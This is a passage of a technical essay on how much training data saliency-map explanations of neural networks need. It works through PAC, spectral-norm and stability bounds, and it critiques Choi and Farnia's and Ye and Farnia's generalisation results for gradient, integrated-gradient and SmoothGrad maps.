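# How much training data interpretable neural network classifiers need, and generalisation bounds for explanation methods

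## Samples, generalisation and explanations: the ideas the rest needs

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights from a sample of labelled examples. People can learn very little from reading millions of weights, so researchers have built methods that produce an *explanation*, meaning any output meant to show what a prediction depends on. For images, the usual kind is a *saliency map*, which scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Researchers in statistical learning theory have long studied how many training examples a classifier needs before its accuracy on the sample carries over to new data. The same question about explanations is much newer, and can easily be asked in several incompatible ways.

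Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, drew two disjoint subsets of 500,000 images each from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained a ResNet50 network on each subset and computed saliency maps from both networks for the same test images. The two networks' maps looked quite different. Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, found that the predicted labels of networks with disjoint training sets match more closely than their saliency maps do.

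How much this matters depends on what the map is for. Ye and Farnia point out that an engineer who wants to know why one particular network misclassified an image needs the map of that network, and its sensitivity to the training data may even help. Others use maps to learn about the world, as medical researchers have done to find the regions of a retinal photograph that relate to anaemia. If training on a different sample of patients would have moved the highlighted region, the region depends on the particular training run, and researchers should not treat it as a finding about retinas.

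### Risk, samples and the simplest bound

The theory assumes that training examples and future examples come independently from the same unknown distribution. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory for non-specialists. The *risk* of a classifier f is its expected loss on a random example from that distribution. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. We can't compute the risk without knowing the distribution, but we can compute the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on the n training examples. *Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing a classifier with the lowest empirical risk from a class H of allowed classifiers. The *generalisation gap* is the risk minus the empirical risk, and the *best network*, written f*, is the member of H with the lowest risk. *Sample complexity* is the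 number of training examples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

For a single classifier chosen before the sample is drawn, the empirical risk is an average of n independent draws, so it converges to the risk as n grows. But training selects a classifier based on the sample, and tends to select one whose empirical risk is lower than its risk. The usual remedy is to bound the gap between empirical risk and risk for every classifier in H at once.

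If H is finite, with |H| members, such a bound is easy to get. Wu, in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard form:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every classifier in H has an empirical risk within ε of its risk. Here ε is the largest gap the learner will accept, δ is the accepted probability that some classifier exceeds it, and ln is the natural logarithm. For one classifier, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average is far from its mean. Summing over the whole class gives at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula. The guarantee also covers the classifier that empirical risk minimisation picks. Its risk exceeds that of f* by at most 2ε, because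 its own empirical risk may be too low by ε and that of f* too high by ε.

With a million classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, about 3,500 examples suffice. Squaring the number of classifiers raises this only to about 6,300, because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Halving ε quadruples the number of examples.

This is an upper bound on the number of examples needed. That many are enough whatever the distribution, but fewer may be enough too. In an example from Wu, someone throws phones from random floors of the Taipei 101 tower to learn the highest floor from which a phone survives. There are 102 candidate rules, and a sharper version of the bound applies because the learner makes no mistakes on the sample. After five throws, the learned rule is wrong on 14 of the 101 floors, but the bound on its error rate, with 90% confidence, is 1.39. Learning theorists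 call such a bound *vacuous*, because an error rate can never exceed 1. After 30 throws, the bound is 0.23 and the true error rate is 0.01.

The counting bound is vacuous for modern networks. A network with 25 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of up to 2^(800,000,000) functions. At ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 110 billion examples. With 500,000 examples, it guarantees only that the error rate is within about 2,300 percentage points of the training error, when the two can't differ by more than 100.

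### Capacity and stability

Counting is crude because many of those functions barely differ from one another. A better bound can replace the count, |H|, with a measure of *capacity*, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any sample. One such measure is the *covering number*, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them on the training inputs.

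*Rademacher complexity* measures flexibility more directly. Attach a random sign rᵢ, either +1 or −1, to each training example zᵢ, and look for the function in the class whose outputs line up best with the signs:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ h(zᵢ) ]

The average E is over the random signs. Rad is 1 if the functions output ±1 and the class can match any pattern of signs, and close to 0 if the class is too limited to fit random signs. The bound uses the complexity of the classifiers' losses. If these losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap in the class is at most 2·Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

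Common networks can fit random labels, so a capacity measure that only counts possible labellings is useless for them. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from that observation and look at two other things: how large the weights are and how confident the predictions are. Their measure of confidence is the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For any margin γ > 0, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

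error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin γ or less) + ‖X‖·C·ln(W)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

where C, the *spectral complexity* of the network, is

C = (∏ᵢ ρᵢsᵢ) · (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The product and the sum run over the layers.

- sᵢ is the *spectral norm* of layer i's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
- ρᵢ is the largest factor by which the layer's fixed nonlinearity can stretch the difference between two inputs. For the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1.
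- bᵢ is the distance of the weights from a reference matrix chosen in advance (zero will often do), found by adding up the lengths of the rows of the difference.
- W is the largest dimension of any layer, counting the input.
- ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the training inputs. It grows roughly like √n, so the middle term as a whole shrinks like 1/√n.

The product ∏ρᵢsᵢ limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. It arises in the proof because Bartlett and colleagues cover one layer at a time, and each later layer can enlarge the small errors left by the covering. They then use the covering number of the whole network to bound its Rademacher complexity.

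Dividing by the margin γ makes sense only if the bound also includes C, which depends on the weight norms. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. A bound that used γ but no norms would improve tenfold without any improvement in the classifier. Here C also grows tenfold, so C/γ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) treats this normalisation as critical to the validity of the bound.

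Bartlett and colleagues tested whether C tracks how networks generalise in practice by training AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of the spectral norms correlated tightly with the difference between test and training error, and the two networks could be distinguished by their normalised margins but not by their raw margins. The bound therefore seems to order learning tasks by difficulty, but this falls well short of giving a usable number of examples. Twenty layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, contribute a factor of about a million, and Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the classical bounds, which are based on the capacity of the whole class, as vacuous for modern deep networks.

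The other route analyses the training procedure rather than the class. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, objected that a bound over all of H covers functions the algorithm may never return. Their example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point using the labels of the closest training points. Its search space has infinite capacity, so capacity bounds are meaningless for it. But replacing one training example affects its predictions only near that example, which is enough for a bound.

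*Algorithmic stability* makes the idea precise. A training algorithm is *uniformly stable* with constant β if, for any two samples that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two resulting classifiers on any test example differ by at most β, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that the expected gap between training and test loss is then at most β. A training example differs from a fresh one only in that the algorithm has seen it. Swapping the two changes the sample in one place, so the expected loss changes by at most β.

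Hardt and colleagues prove stability for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which repeatedly picks an example at random and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. Their argument compares two runs that make the same random picks from samples differing in one example. Each step picks the differing example with probability 1/n. At every other step both runs use the same example, so they drift apart only because their weights already differ. For smooth convex losses and small enough steps, β is at most (2K²/n) times the sum of the step sizes, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which the argument also needs a limit on the number of steps. The result concerns the average over samples, whereas the capacity bounds above hold for all but a fraction δ of samples.

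### The saliency maps

Write f_c(x) for the score that the network gives class c on input x. The *simple gradient* map is the vector of slopes of that score, one for each pixel value:

SimpleGrad(x) = ∇ₓ f_c(x)

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a linear classifier to motivate explaining a network by its gradient. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight is the pixel's importance. Near any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the gradient is that function's weight vector. To display the gradient, the paper takes absolute values and, for colour images, the largest value across the colour channels.

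Two trained networks can have nearly the same scores but very different slopes. Suppose their scores differ by a ripple, 0.01·sin(1000x), along some direction x. The scores never differ by more than 0.01, so the labels almost always agree, but the slopes can differ by 10. Training on labels constrains the scores but does very little to remove a ripple of this kind. Real networks seem to have similar ripples. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) followed the slopes for a single pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the slopes still changed sharply. This helps explain how two networks can give the same labels but different maps.

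Smilkov and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = E[∇ₓ f_c(x + z)], with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each pixel. In practice one draws m noisy copies and averages their gradients. On ImageNet pictures, the maps looked best with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range. In the example above, σ = 0.01 would remove almost all of the ripple, but the map would then describe a blurred version of the network. The *smoothing error* is the distance between a network's smoothed and unsmoothed maps.

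A gradient can also be too small. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to argue for *integrated gradients*, which adds up slopes along the straight line from a neutral baseline x⁰, such as a black image, to the input:

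IntegratedGrad(x) = (x − x⁰) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇ₓ f_c(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by that pixel's average slope. With baseline 0 and input 2, the example gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores over all pixels add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x⁰), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, whose units still correspond to places in the image. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map, adds the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for some standard networks.

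### Four questions about how much data

People who write that interpretable classifiers need more data, or less, may have any of four questions in mind.

If the classifier itself must be readable, such as a short rule or a small decision tree, the learner works within an *interpretable subclass* of H and has to find a nearly best member of it. A subclass can't be larger than the class, so the finite-class bound on the number of examples needed is never higher. Suppose the rules have the form "these conditions all hold" over 100 yes-or-no features. If a rule may use any number of conditions, there are 3¹⁰⁰ rules, and about 22,700 examples suffice at ε = δ = 0.05. If a rule may use at most three conditions, about 3,600 suffice. But the best short rule may be a poor classifier. More data reduces only what Sterkenburg and colleagues call the *estimation error*, the excess risk of the learned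 classifier over the best in its class. It doesn't reduce the *approximation error*, the risk of that best classifier.

Keeping the full class of networks and explaining the result afterwards raises a different problem, which is how many examples it takes to recover the explanation of the best network. Choi and Farnia set it up this way. If I(f, x) is the explanation of f at input x, the loss is its distance from the explanation of f*:

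‖I(f, x) − I(f*, x)‖₂

The *explanation gap* is the average of this loss over the whole distribution minus its average over the training inputs. Choi and Farnia note that a small gap is necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient, because both averages might be large. The prediction loss can be computed on the training inputs because their labels are known, but the explanation loss can't be computed even there, because f* is unknown. Ye and Farnia use a different target, the average map over all training samples of the same size. The loss then measures how consistent the maps are, but consistent maps may all be misleading in the same way.

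The third question arises when the explainer is itself a fitted model, such as a small decision tree trained to imitate a network. The network is fixed, and the sample consists of inputs paired with the network's outputs. The explainer succeeds if it has high *fidelity*, meaning that it closely matches the network on inputs not used to fit it. The finite-class bound applies here too, with H as the class of explainers and disagreement with the network as the loss. The inputs need no human labels, and fidelity doesn't depend on whether the network's predictions are correct.

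Lastly, computing one explanation takes some number of *queries*, or evaluations of an already trained network at chosen inputs. The simple gradient takes a single backward pass through the network. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in SmoothGrad maps beyond 50 noisy copies. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, and compare it with a method based on Shapley values, a way of sharing out credit that comes from economics. That method switches features from the baseline to the input one at a time and averages over many orderings, and a single ordering of a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 calls. These numbers are about computing time. Averaging over a million noisy copies would estimate each ResNet50's own SmoothGrad map very precisely, but it would not remove the differences between the two networks' maps.

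## Capacity bounds for gradient explanations

Bartlett and colleagues' bound limits how much worse a network can predict on new data than on its training sample. In a 2023 preprint, Choi and Farnia extend the argument from the network's scores to its saliency maps. They argue that a network needs more training data for its maps to generalise than for its predictions to do so. Their claim applies to ordinary networks explained after training, not to short rules or small trees.

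The error of a map is again its distance from the map of the best network, f*, for the same input. L̂(f) is the average error over the training inputs and L(f) is the average over the whole distribution, so the explanation gap is L(f) − L̂(f). Both maps explain the score of the true class, even when the network predicts a different one. For the simple gradient, the distance is in units of slope (change in score per unit of pixel value), so a distance of 1 could be large for one network and negligible for another.

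### Theorem 1 and the sum over layers

The theorem covers networks that alternate weight matrices A₁, …, A_L with fixed nonlinearities φ₁, …, φ_{L−1}, called *activations*:

f(x) = A_L φ_{L−1}(A_{L−1} ⋯ φ₁(A₁x))

As in the prediction bound, sᵢ is the spectral norm of Aᵢ, W is the largest dimension of any layer, and C is the spectral complexity. Choi and Farnia make three assumptions. The slope of each activation φᵢ never exceeds ρᵢ in size, and neither does the rate at which that slope changes. The explanation loss never exceeds some number M. And the norm ‖X‖ of the training inputs is at most B. Then, up to constants and with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

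explanation gap ≤ M√(ln(1/δ)/n) + B·S·C·ln(n)·ln(W)/n

S = Σᵢ ρ₁s₁ · ρ₂s₂ ⋯ ρᵢsᵢ, with i running from 1 to L

Choi and Farnia state the same bound for the simple gradient and for integrated gradients. Leaving aside the margin and the logarithms, its second term is S times the matching term in Bartlett and colleagues' bound for predictions. Choi and Farnia interpret S as the added difficulty of generalisation for explanations.

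For three layers with spectral norm 2 and activations with ρᵢ = 1, the products up to each layer are 2, 4 and 8, so S = 14. If the three norms are 0.5 instead, S = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, and by this formula the maps add nothing to the bound. If every norm is exactly 1, S is the number of layers. For twenty layers of norm 2, S is about two million, in addition to the factor of about a million already in C.

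With ordinary data, B grows like √n because ‖X‖ grows with every training input. The term then shrinks like 1/√n, and offsetting a factor of 14 takes 14² = 196 times the data. If B stayed fixed as the sample grew, the term would shrink like 1/n, and 14 times the data would be enough, ignoring the logarithm. But B could stay fixed only if the images got fainter as their number grew, and in that case the first term of the bound, which doesn't contain S, would soon dominate.

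I would not put much weight on the 14 or the 196, partly because comparing two upper bounds can't prove that maps need more data.

 

The comparison also treats a tolerance of 0.05 as equally strict for an error rate and for a distance between gradients. No gradient of the three-layer network can be longer than the product of its layer norms, which is 8, so two of its gradient maps can differ by at most 16. If we measure the explanation gap as a share of that maximum, the capacity term for the maps is 14 × 8/16 = 7 times a quantity that both bounds share. For predictions at a margin of 1, the capacity term is 8 times that quantity, slightly more than for the maps.

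### How the proof works, and where it slips

The proof begins with the chain rule, which writes the gradient as a product:

∇ₓ f_c(x) = A₁ᵀ D₁ A₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ D_{L−1} a

Here a is the row of A_L that produces the score of class c, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activations in layer i at the input x. Adding a small matrix Δ to one weight matrix, Aₖ, changes the gradient in two ways. The direct effect comes from Aₖ being a factor in the product. The indirect effect arises because the new weights change the inputs to the activations in layer k and later layers, which changes the slopes in Dₖ, Dₖ₊₁ and so on.

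To keep the formulas short, let every ρᵢ be 1, and write P for the product of all the spectral norms. The direct effect is at most P‖Δ‖/sₖ. For the indirect effect, the input to the activations in layer i moves by at most ‖x‖·(s₁⋯sᵢ)·‖Δ‖/sₖ, and the slopes there can move by no more than that. Adding everything up gives

change in gradient ≤ (P‖Δ‖/sₖ) · (1 + ‖x‖·Σᵢ s₁⋯sᵢ), with i running from k to L − 1

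The sum over layers in Theorem 1 comes from the indirect effect. The same change in Aₖ alters a score by at most (P‖Δ‖/sₖ)·‖x‖, which has no such sum.

Choi and Farnia's Lemma 1 has only the sum inside the second bracket. It omits the 1 for the direct effect and the factor ‖x‖, and its sum runs one layer further, to L. As stated, the lemma fails for a network with two layers of one weight each, both 0.5, and an activation that passes its input on unchanged. Here f(x) = w₂w₁x and the gradient is w₂w₁, so raising w₁ by a small amount t raises the gradient by 0.5t, but the lemma allows at most 0.375t. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) contains a lemma for the gradient of the training loss that includes both missing parts. Ye and Farnia also include the largest input norm in their later bound on the same quantity.

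The next step is to build a cover of the class of gradients. For each layer, one picks a finite set of matrices such that every allowed matrix is close to one of them in its effect on the training inputs. Each combination of one matrix per layer gives a network, and the gradients of these networks form the cover. The number of combinations is the product of the sizes of the sets, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the sizes.

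Some layers need larger covers than others. If layer k may contribute a share αₖ of the total error ε, the bound on the logarithm of its covering number is proportional to (bₖ/sₖ)²/αₖ², where bₖ is the row-length norm from the spectral complexity. The shares must add up to 1, and the sum of these bounds over all layers is smallest when αₖ is proportional to (bₖ/sₖ)^(2/3). The sum is then proportional to (Σₖ (bₖ/sₖ)^(2/3))³, and its square root gives the last factor of C, with its power of 3/2. Altogether, the logarithm of the covering number at precision ε is at most K/ε², where √K is roughly B·S·C times a logarithmic factor in W.

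Dudley's entropy integral then turns covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity. A coarse cover has few members but leaves large errors, and a fine cover has the opposite problem. Dudley's method approximates each function through a chain of finer and finer covers and adds up the cost of the links. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, for losses between 0 and 1, it gives

Rad ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to √n

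where N(ε) is the covering number and α can be any positive number. Since √(ln N(ε)) is at most √K/ε, the integral is at most √K·ln(√n/α). Setting α = 1/n gives

Rad ≤ 4/n^(3/2) + 18·√K·ln(n)/n

The standard Rademacher bound then yields Theorem 1, after rescaling for losses as large as M.

The error in Lemma 1 probably doesn't invalidate the theorem. The cover accounts for the missing input norm, because B is computed from the lengths of the inputs. For this, B has to be the square root of the summed squared lengths, as in Bartlett and colleagues' paper, but Choi and Farnia define their matrix norm as the spectral norm, which can be smaller. The direct effect is still missing. A gradient can be as long at a faint image as at a bright one, so covering the direct effect separately seems to need √n where the indirect effect needs B. That would replace B·S in the theorem with B·S + √n, and the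 extra factor relative to predictions would become S + √n/B.

The correction is small for typical images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. If they lie between 0 and 1 with a root-mean-square of 0.5, the image has length 28, and √n/B is about 0.04. But rescaling all inputs to length 1 makes the correction 1, and the network with norms of 0.5 then has an extra factor of 1.875 instead of 0.875.

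Another correction lowers the estimate. The last layer has no activation after it, so the sum only needs to run to layer L − 1. For the three layers of norm 2, the sum is then 2 + 4 = 6 instead of 14, and the increase in data needed falls from 196 times to 36 times.

For integrated gradients, the appendix also includes a factor of E² that the theorem omits, where E is the largest difference between a pixel and its baseline. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline is black, E is at most 1 and omitting the factor is harmless. If pixel values go up to 255, E² can reach 65,025. One factor of E would be expected, since integrated gradients multiply the average slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, but the second seems to come from counting that difference again in the cover.

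### Networks with ReLU activations

Theorem 1 requires the slope of each activation to change gradually. ReLU doesn't meet this condition, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For example, when b moves from 0.999 to 1.001, the output of f(x) = max(0, x − b) at x = 1 changes by only 0.001, but its slope drops from 1 to 0. A cover of the weights, however fine, can therefore leave an error of 1 in the gradient, so the proof doesn't work for ReLU.

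One might replace ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β. With β = 40 it stays within 0.02 of ReLU everywhere, but its slope can change at a rate of up to 10, so ρᵢ has to be 10. In the three-layer network with norms of 2, which has two activations, the product of the layer factors rises from 8 to 800 and S from 14 to 1,220, making the capacity term almost 9,000 times larger. Part of this increase is avoidable, since the theorem uses one number for both the slope and its rate of change, and the slope of softplus never exceeds 1. But any bound that depends on the rate of change will get worse as the approximation gets closer to ReLU.

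A different measure of capacity avoids the problem. The *VC dimension* of a class of yes-or-no functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and the *pseudo-dimension* extends this to functions with numerical outputs. Yang, Yang and Xiang (2023), in *Nearly Optimal VC-Dimension and Pseudo-Dimension Bounds for Deep Neural Network Derivatives*, bound both quantities for the derivatives of ReLU networks with at most N units per layer and L hidden layers. Both are at most a constant times

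N²L²·log₂(L)·log₂(N)

where the constant doesn't depend on N or L. The difficulty is that a derivative is a long product in which the factors depend on one another. An earlier analysis ignored those dependencies, and its bound on the generalisation error grew like L^(5/2) with depth. By tracking them, Yang and colleagues reduce this to L, apart from logarithms.

They apply the result to losses that compare a network's values and slopes with those of a target function, as when researchers use networks to solve differential equations. They conclude that such a loss does not need substantially more sample points than one that compares values alone, because the two errors grow at the same rate with width and depth. The explanation loss also compares a network's slopes with those of a fixed function, so this conclusion bears directly on Choi and Farnia's question and suggests the opposite answer.

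The two results don't contradict each other. The sum S measures how fast slopes can change as the weights change, while a dimension count depends only on which patterns the class can produce, so a jump in slope adds no more to it than a gradual change. Together, the results show that the extra factor is specific to one way of measuring capacity. Neither way gives a usable estimate of how many images are needed. For a network with 1,000 units in each of 10 layers, N²L² alone is 100 million, and *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes standard norm-based bounds as very loose for deep convolutional networks.

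### SmoothGrad and Stein's lemma

Choi and Farnia's Theorem 2 concerns SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ. It needs no condition on how fast the slopes change, so it covers ReLU. The reason is Stein's lemma:

E[∇f(x + z)] = E[(z/σ²)·f(x + z)], with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The lemma expresses the average of gradients on the left side using only outputs on the right. In one dimension, it follows from integration by parts. The Gaussian density p(z) has derivative −(z/σ²)·p(z), so moving the derivative from f to p turns the integral of f′(x + z)·p(z) into the integral of (z/σ²)·f(x + z)·p(z).

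With the lemma one can bound the difference between two smoothed maps by the difference between the two networks' scores. Consider again the two networks whose scores differ by a ripple of height 0.01 and whose slopes differ by as much as 10. With σ = 0.01, the lemma limits the difference between the smoothed slopes to 0.8. (The true difference is far smaller, because the noise averages over many waves of the ripple.) Since no slopes of activations appear in the argument, there is no sum over layers. Theorem 2 has √d/σ in place of S, where d is the number of input values:

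explanation gap ≤ M√(ln(1/δ)/n) + B·C·(√d/σ)·ln(n)·ln(W)/n

Choi and Farnia conclude that Gaussian smoothing acts as regularisation, a restriction that reduces the generalisation gap but also lowers accuracy on the training data.

For 32 × 32 colour images, √d is about 55, so √d/σ is below 14 only when σ exceeds about 4, which is four times the whole range if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. At the noise levels that Smilkov and colleagues preferred, 10–20% of the range, √d/σ is between about 280 and 550. By these two theorems, smoothing a small network's maps by the usual amount would make the guarantee much worse.

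The appendix further weakens the case for σ > 4. Choi and Farnia bound the effect of a weight change on the smoothed map by the product of the noisy image's length and the noise's length, divided by σ². Relative to the effect on the score, this gives a factor of about √d/σ + d/‖x‖. The second term doesn't shrink as σ grows, because stronger noise also makes the noisy images longer. For an image of length 28, that term is about 110, so no amount of noise brings the total below 14.

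To drop the second part, the proof assumes that B is at least of the order of σ√d, although the theorem allows every σ > 0. B covers the whole sample, while σ√d is the length of the noise on a single image, so the assumption looks milder than it is. If we compare the noise with the one image it is added to, σ should be no larger than about the root-mean-square pixel value, which was 0.5 above. But the theorem would need σ > 4 to beat a factor of 14.

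There is a simple way to improve the bound. The factor √d enters because Choi and Farnia use the full length of the noise vector, which is about σ√d. But the difference between two smoothed maps is a single vector, and only the noise along its direction contributes to its length. The component of the noise in any one direction has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. Ye and Farnia use this in the appendix of their later paper, together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to show that

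‖difference between smoothed maps‖ ≤ (1/σ) · √(E[(difference between scores at x + z)²])

They also rescale the noisy images so they are never longer than the longest allowed input, which removes the part that failed to shrink. The map then explains the network together with this rescaling step. They need the result for a stability bound, but it also seems to fit the capacity argument, where it would replace √d/σ with 1/σ. At σ = 0.15, the factor would be about 7. It would be smaller than the 14 in Theorem 1 once σ exceeds 0.07, and smaller than the corrected value of 6 once σ exceeds 0.17, a value within the range people use.

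The proof of Theorem 2 also includes the sum over layers, S, in the covering bound but drops it from the final result without explanation. If S belonged in the result, SmoothGrad would have a worse bound than the simple gradient whenever σ is below √d. S most likely doesn't belong there, because Stein's lemma removes the activation slopes that produce the sum, and the lines containing S closely match lines in the proof of Theorem 1. So Ye and Farnia's version of the argument still supports the qualitative claim that smoothing replaces the sum over layers with a factor that falls as σ rises. Theorem 2's factor of √d/σ holds at best for weak noise.

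Even a correct bound of this kind would partly reflect the shrinking of the maps themselves. If a network's scores always lie between −1 and 1, Stein's lemma limits the length of its SmoothGrad map to 1/σ, so as σ grows, the maps of all such networks shrink towards zero and move closer together. The target also changes, since the loss in Theorem 2 compares the learned network's smoothed map with the smoothed map of f*, not its unsmoothed map.

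### What a small explanation gap means

Choi and Farnia motivate their theorems by asking how many training samples accurate maps require, but a small gap doesn't guarantee an accurate map. If the learned network's map is at distance 3 from the map of f* at every input, L and L̂ are both 3, so the gap is zero even though the map is inaccurate.

This can happen with an untrained network. If we fix random weights before drawing the sample, L̂ is an average of n independent distances, so with a few thousand images it will usually be close to L, even though the maps have nothing to do with the task.

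A small gap is useful for predictions because training lowers the error on the sample, and the gap limits how much higher the error can be on new data. But ordinary training does nothing to lower L̂, which depends on the unknown f*.

The proofs require only a fixed reference whose maps are not too far from those in the class. They don't use the fact that f* is the best network, so the same bound would hold for the distance to the maps of an arbitrary network chosen in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether training brings the maps closer to those of f*.

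f* may also not have a single map to recover. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 0 for two classes give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 3. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of the last weight matrix leaves every probability and the usual training loss unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each score. As long as the new weights stay within the norm limits, the class contains many best networks with different maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out more generally that the gradients of the scores can be arbitrary even if the model generalises perfectly. Explaining the difference between two classes' scores removes this particular ambiguity, because anything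 added to both scores cancels.

Answering Choi and Farnia's question would require a link between good predictions and good maps. Ye and Farnia's inequality partly provides this link for SmoothGrad. If σ = 0.15 and a network's scores differ from those of f* by a root-mean-square average of 0.01 over noisy copies of an image, then its smoothed map is within 0.07 of the smoothed map of f*. But the scores have to be close, not just the predicted labels, and they have to be close on noisy images, which ordinary training data may not include. The ripple example shows that no similar inequality holds for the simple gradient.

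## Stability bounds for saliency maps

Where Choi and Farnia bound the explanation gap for a whole class of networks, Ye and Farnia analyse the training procedure, and ask how far a map can move when one training example changes. They also give up the best network f* as the standard of comparison. Their reference for an input x with label y is an average map:

Ref(x, y) = E[Sal(A(S), x, y)]

Here A(S) is the network that training algorithm A produces from sample S, and Sal is that network's saliency map for the score of class y. The average runs over all samples of n examples and over the algorithm's random choices.

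Using the average map as the reference avoids one difficulty with f*, which may not have a single map to recover. The average map is unique for a given training procedure and sample size. We can also estimate it by training several networks and averaging their maps, but we cannot compute the map of f*. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses a similar reference for language models, correlating each retrained model's explanation with the mean explanation of the others.

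The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the average of all the simple gradient maps is the gradient of the average score. The reference is therefore the map of an ensemble containing every network that the procedure could have produced.

The drawback is that the average map used as the reference changes with the size of the training set (from 50,000 images to 500,000, for example), the architecture and the length of training. So a theorem about the distance to this average can't show that maps approach a correct answer as the data grow.

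### Replacing one example

The error of a map is now its distance from Ref(x, y). Take two samples S and S′ that differ in one example. The *stability error* is the largest value, over all such pairs and all labelled inputs, of

E[error of the map from A(S) − error of the map from A(S′)]

where the average is over the algorithm's random choices. Ye and Farnia's first theorem is that the expected explanation gap is at most the stability error.

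The proof uses the swapping argument that Hardt and colleagues apply to predictions, with the map error as the loss. Replacing a training example with a fresh one changes the sample in only one place, so the average error changes by at most the stability error.

The argument only requires that both networks' maps be compared with the same reference. By the triangle inequality, the two errors then differ by at most the distance between the maps, so one can bound the stability error without knowing the reference. As with the capacity bounds, a small gap doesn't mean that the maps are accurate.

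### Two runs of gradient descent

To bound the stability error, Ye and Farnia adapt Hardt and colleagues' proof for non-convex losses. The proof again compares two runs, one on S and the other on S′, that start from the same weights and make the same random picks. The step size at step t is at most c/t, for some constant c.

Choose some early step t₀. The probability that the runs have met the differing example by then is at most t₀/n, and in that case the proof charges the largest possible map error, M. Otherwise the weights are still identical at t₀. From then on, each step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two sets of weights by up to 1 + βc/t, and these factors build up to about (T/t₀)^(βc) by the last step, T. The differing example comes up with probability 1/n at each step and adds at most 2cK/t to the distance. Altogether,

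stability error ≤ M·t₀/n + G·(2K/(β(n − 1)))·(T/t₀)^(βc)

- K limits how fast the training loss on one example can change with the weights.
- β limits how fast the gradient of that loss can change with the weights.
- G limits how fast the map can change with the weights.

A later t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice gives

stability error ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cKG)^(1/(βc+1)) · (TM)^(βc/(βc+1))

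Ye and Farnia print the first factor as 1 + βc, where Hardt and colleagues have 1 + 1/(βc). The two are equal at βc = 1, but when βc is below 1, the printed constant is lower than the proof supports.

What remains is to find M and G for each kind of map. Let sᵢ be the largest spectral norm that layer i may have, P the product of these norms over all L layers, and R the greatest length of an input. Also define

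Dᵢ = Σⱼ (s₁s₂⋯sᵢ)/sⱼ, with j running from 1 to i

so that DᵢR limits how fast the output of layer i can change with the weights. For both maps M = 2P, because no gradient is longer than P. The other constant is

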